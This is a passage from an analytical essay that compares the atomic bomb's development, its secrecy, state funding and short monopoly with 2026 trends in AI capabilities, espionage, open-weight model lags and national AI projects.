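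The same data give a much higher chance if jumps are counted per new record instead of per year. Grace also found that 1.4% of new data points were large jumps. If an AI measure set five new records a year, each with a 1.4% chance of being a large jump, the chance of at least one large jump in ten years would be about 50%, compared with 1% using the yearly rate. Many of the trends ran for centuries with few records, so neither rate applies directly to a field that sets records every few months.

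Two of the histories were about AI itself, and neither had a clear jump. Computer chess improved so smoothly that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stood out. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short trend.

### Predicting from theory

Physicists predicted the atomic bomb from physics, but they could not have predicted it from a chart of earlier explosives. When a uranium nucleus splits, the pieces weigh about 0.09% less than the original, and the lost mass becomes energy according to E = mc².

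0.0009 × (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 8 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram

That is about 19 million times the energy in TNT. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used known atomic masses to calculate the energy of a single fission within weeks of the discovery of fission. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), notes that the American government approved the Manhattan Project mainly because of pen-and-paper calculations. No one had yet produced a chain reaction, and the world's supply of uranium-235 and plutonium was tiny.

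The calculations could be badly wrong in detail. In 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls put the critical mass of uranium-235 at about 600 grams, when a bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms. But they were right that a bomb was possible and would be enormously powerful, which was what mattered to a government. Atomic masses alone also could not show when a bomb would become possible, since they had been known for years before anyone found a way to release the energy.

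Barak argues that AI has no comparable theory. Researchers can predict scores on particular tests a little way ahead, but not what AI will be able to do years from now or what a given score will mean in practice. He warns that people rely instead on surveys of experts, which look quantitative but aren't based on any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the theory is missing, though they draw a much gloomier conclusion. Without one, nobody can tell whether AI has an equivalent of the energy gap that physicists could point to in 1939.

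### AI trends in 2026

Recent AI progress can be measured. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured the ability to exploit software flaws, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

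The choice of trend matters here, as it did with gunpowder. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that the writer Ramez Naam found that Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's own models but not the trend across all companies. On that reading, Anthropic had moved from behind its rival OpenAI to narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison meant much.

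The hacking trend has also become steeper. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the British government estimates that AI's hacking abilities double every four months, down from eight. This would not be a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because it is not a single leap. It still deserves attention because Grace saw a sharp change of pace in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump.

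A smooth line on a chart would not rule out sudden effects. Rob Wiblin made this point in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* about the hacking tests, which do not capture the ability to find serious unknown flaws in important software. A model might improve steadily for years before it reaches the level needed to break into a well-defended system.

The gap between seven months and seven thousand years also overstates the difference between the two jumps, because the underlying trends moved at very different speeds. Explosive power took about 620 years to double, while AI's hacking abilities took four months. The table shows how long the same gains would take on each trend. At the faster AI rate, seven months of progress is a 3.4-fold gain, but this is only a rough guide to Mythos because Epoch AI used a different scale.

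| Gain | Explosives before 1945 | AI hacking, doubling every 8 months | AI hacking, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold | about 1,080 years | 14 months | 7 months |
| 2,500-fold, as in 1945 | about 6,970 years | 7.5 years | 3.8 years |

AI Impacts calls a jump a moderate discontinuity only if it puts a technology at least ten years ahead of its earlier trend. On a trend that doubles every four months, ten years of progress is thirty doublings, or a billionfold gain. If AI's hacking abilities rose 2,500-fold overnight, as much as explosive power did in 1945, they would be less than four years ahead of such a trend, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

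## Would AI repeat the bomb's secrecy, state control and short monopoly?

The jump in explosive power came from a secret government project, and for four years only one country had the bomb. Some people expect AI to develop in the same way. Whether they are right depends on whether the causes at work in the 1940s still apply.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treated the war years as something close to an experiment, because all five major powers tried to build a bomb, with different results. He also warned against expecting AI to repeat this history, because the world was not on the brink of total war when he wrote, AI is not in itself a weapon, and companies might develop it instead of rival national programmes. He compared the history to a traveller's account of a nearby country, useful for learning about possible dangers but not as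 a map.

### Secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a neutron chain reaction in London in 1933. He feared what Nazi Germany might do with the idea, so he applied for a patent and later gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The idea stayed secret for several years, mainly because almost nobody else thought of it.

That changed when the discovery of fission became public in January 1939. Within about a week, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and J. Robert Oppenheimer all saw that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard asked Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet. Fermi wanted to publish but gave way in March, when Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller outvoted him. Joliot-Curie's team refused and published in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April. Their second paper showed that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 29 April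 German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a project immediately afterwards.

French silence would probably not have delayed Germany for long, since three physicists had worked out the main idea in a week. Secrecy may have mattered more for details that were easier to get wrong. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly and gave it up, which left them dependent on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. It is uncertain whether secrecy kept the Germans from correcting this mistake, because Soviet scientists published accurate measurements of graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans appear not to have noticed.

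Once the American government took over, secrecy hid the work from the public much better than from the Soviet Union. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was particularly worried that Congress would discover the budget and cut it off. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's staff but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Boaz Barak notes on his blog, Windows on Theory, that the secrecy also tipped off physicists in Germany, Russia and Japan, who noticed that their American colleagues had stopped publishing in journals and guessed why.

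Historians disagree about how much time the spying saved. Ord gives the usual estimate of one to two years. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, which implies a saving of two to three years. Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that the spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to check everything they received. That is a useful caution, but checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. The spies also revealed in 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, more than two years before the United States published the fact.

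Governments had hesitated to pay for an atomic bomb because they might spend a fortune and get nothing. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that a bomb could work, so no country needed spies to learn that secret. Stalin expanded his programme at once.

AI started out much more open than the bomb. Researchers published many of its basic methods, and companies have released many models as open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the full recipe for the training data. The American government did roughly the reverse in August 1945, when it published an official account of how it had made uranium-235 and plutonium but left out the design of the plutonium bomb. A spy who stole that design still needed plutonium to build the bomb, while anyone who copies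 a model's weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it.

Ord expects spying to work against AI projects too. He thinks key ideas would reach rivals within two months to two years, even with security as tight as the bomb laboratory's. A leading developer therefore could not count on having time to work on safety after building a powerful system. He concedes that the Soviet Union had an unusual advantage in the 1940s, because many educated people in the West sympathised with communism. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that spies would matter more if AI advances through a few abstract insights than if it advances mainly through larger computers.

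Companies became more secretive in 2026. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but in June it released a model of the same class to the public with extra safeguards. Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights during the summer and decided against it.

A closer parallel to 1939 came in December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had made the discoveries separately, much as Fermi and Joliot-Curie had, which suggests that another laboratory could make them too. Rivals also learned from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find.

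The comparison fails on defence because the owners of computer systems can switch to newer codes that the weaknesses don't affect, while Szilard had no protection to offer against a chain reaction. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems to these codes in the first half of 2027. Secrecy is much more likely to hold if it has to last only until defenders are ready than if it is meant to last for years.

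Anthropic also made some of its cryptography research public. A few days earlier, it had published four papers on the newer codes, based on results from an internal version of its Claude model. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one paper described a new method of attack that was far too slow to be a practical danger.

### State control

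The American government took three years to commit to the bomb. President Roosevelt set up a committee in October 1939, after a warning from Szilard and Albert Einstein, but it spent only about $15 million before late 1942. In 1941 the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, received a British report on how to build a bomb and filed it without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and helped persuade American scientists to press for a much larger effort. Groves took charge in September 1942, and the United States spent $1.8 billion over the next three years, more than a hundred times as much as before.

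Most of the money went to factories and the material they made. In Ord's breakdown, 60% of the total went to the Oak Ridge site, which mainly separated uranium-235, 20% to the plutonium plant at Hanford, and about 8% to scientific work. The British report had estimated that a plant making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost over forty times that. Haste raised the cost because Groves's managers pursued several methods at once in case some failed.

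Estimates of the Manhattan Project's share of American GDP range from 0.05% to almost 1%. Ord gives 0.05% in one passage and 0.4% in others, and his annual figures support 0.4%. The project cost $1.83 billion up to August 1945, and 51% of that was spent in 1944, when American GDP was about $224 billion, so its share that year was about 0.4%.

spending in 1944 = 0.51 × $1.83 billion = $0.93 billion

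share of GDP in 1944 = 0.93 ÷ 224 = 0.4%

Barak's "almost 1 percent" is the project's entire cost, rounded to $2 billion, divided by one year's GDP. That is a reasonable way to describe the total, but spending on the project did not reach 1% of GDP in any year. The total was a modest expense for a country at war, equal to about nine days of military spending.

No company would have paid to develop an atomic bomb, since it has no commercial use. Barak points out that AI, by contrast, can help with almost any goal, including defence against the harms it makes possible. Businesses and consumers pay for it, so companies can raise the money to build it themselves. Nuclear fission has peaceful uses too, but it produced no commercial electricity until the 1950s, long after governments had taken control of the technology.

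Some have nonetheless predicted or proposed a state project for AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running some form of AGI project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation.

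Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today, and the Apollo moon programme's about $244 billion. They estimated that a national AI project could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 needed. The project would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and they thought the government could arrange that much power. They did not predict that such a project would happen, and noted that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

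Even the higher Apollo figure was roughly what American companies were already on course to spend on AI hardware. The government would therefore mainly pool chips that companies already own, rather than supply money that nobody else would, as it had to in 1942. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year.

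As of December 2026, private companies still build the leading American models, and the federal government influences them mainly through voluntary commitments. Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, but the government would be taking over an existing industry, whereas Groves had to build one from nothing.

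### The race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb drove many of the scientists who worked on the American one. Haydn Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that the race with Germany was largely an illusion. Hitler decided against a full programme in June 1942, three months before Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, so nearly all the American spending came after Germany had dropped out. German officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the labour and materials elsewhere. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the project, resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, but no other scientist did the same.

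Belfield accepts that the scientists were "arguably right" to start work on the bomb, given what they knew. Ord defends them more firmly. Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it could have afforded a serious attempt, and in April 1942 its reactor experiments were about three months ahead of the American ones. The decision to continue is harder to defend. Ord finds it surprising that the Americans and British spied so little on the German programme before 1944, given how much they feared it.

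How much harm the mistake did depends on when the bomb would otherwise have arrived. Belfield suggests that the project may have brought it forward by a decade. Without the project, the bomb might not have arrived until after Stalin's death in 1953, when international control might have had a better chance. Barak expects a delay of only several years, after which a number of countries would probably have built bombs at about the same time. Barak's version seems more likely, given how many countries had the idea in 1939, and it makes the benefit of waiting much less clear.

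Belfield worries that American experts will one day support a sprint to AGI because they fear a Chinese project that doesn't exist. Readers objected that he had chosen two cases of overestimated rivals, when the United States had also badly underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. He replied that he meant the story as a caution, not a general pattern. Outsiders can at least judge Chinese AI better than anyone could judge German physics in 1942, because Chinese companies release strong models that anyone can test. Outsiders can tell from those releases that the commercial competition is real, but not whether the Chinese government has begun a secret sprint, which Belfield wants people to establish first.

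### The monopoly

The American monopoly lasted from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Later leads were shorter. By Ord's dates, the Soviet Union was one to three years behind on the hydrogen bomb, depending on which test counts as the first, and one year behind on the intercontinental missile.

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Paul Christiano guessed that four years was enough for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to prevail over all rivals if the leader chose to. He thought two years probably was not. He asked people who knew the history better to correct him, and several readers disagreed. They argued that the United States had few bombs and would have had to deliver them in slow B-29s, past a new generation of jet fighters. The Soviet army could have responded by invading Western Europe. They also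 argued that American leaders did not know how long their lead would last, and that killing millions of people outside a war of self-defence might have been politically impossible.

One reader answered that the stockpile was small because the United States had chosen not to use its advantage. The reader argued that if wartime production had continued, a few successful attacks on the capital and the main centres of war production would have forced a surrender.

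Production figures support this only in part. Estimates from just after the war put American capacity at 16 to 18 bombs a year, enough for about 30 by the middle of 1947 and nearly 50 a year later. Declassified figures show the United States had 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. Restraint and neglect therefore kept the arsenal to perhaps half its potential size at first, but by 1948 it was about as large as the early estimates implied.

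The American monopoly on the bomb did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. But *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South while only the Americans had the bomb, and agreed in 1950, partly because he expected his own bomb to deter them. The monopoly made Stalin more cautious but did not let the United States dictate to him. Christiano's claim depends on whether a more ruthless government could have done so, which we can only guess.

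Leads in AI are much shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best open-weight models with publicly available closed ones. As of 3 December 2026, a closed model had first matched the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, 93 days earlier, and that of Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days earlier. Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in hacking. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

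These figures may understate the full lead, because they leave out any stronger models that companies have not released. But they are all well under a year, while the monopoly on the bomb lasted four years.

One reader of Christiano's post thought the bomb a poor analogy for AI because software is much faster to reproduce. The United States invented the bomb in 1945 but could not mass-produce it until after 1950, while a developer can copy finished software almost at once. A company with a better model could therefore use its lead immediately. But rivals who obtained the model could copy it just as fast, which would make the lead harder to keep.

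Copies still need chips to run on, and chips are hard to make. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, which made a uranium bomb difficult for the Soviet Union. The stolen plutonium design helped it get round the shortage, since its poorer ore was good enough to make plutonium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues from this that controls on materials and controls on information depend on each other. A country that restricted chip exports but let its best models leak would lose part of the benefit of the restrictions, because training a model from scratch takes far more computing power than running a few copies of it.

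A short lead could still matter if AI improves fast enough. Another reader pointed out that a four-year lead in tanks, fighter aircraft or codebreaking would also have decided the Second World War, so the value of a lead depends on the pace of progress as well as its length. If AI's hacking abilities double every four months, as the British government estimates, a lead of six or seven months is roughly a threefold advantage. That is far less than the bomb's advantage over TNT, but it would grow if progress accelerated and the lead stayed the same length.

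A country that led in AI today would also face a danger that the United States did not face in 1945, because its main rivals have nuclear weapons. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who study technology and national security, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this limits what even a large lead in AI could achieve. To escape the threat of retaliation, the leader would have to destroy or disable almost all of a rival's weapons at once, or build defences that could stop them. A single surviving submarine might carry up to 200 warheads. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect rivals to respond with decoys, jamming and quieter submarines as AI gets better at finding their weapons, but they acknowledge that very rapid progress in AI could change their conclusion.
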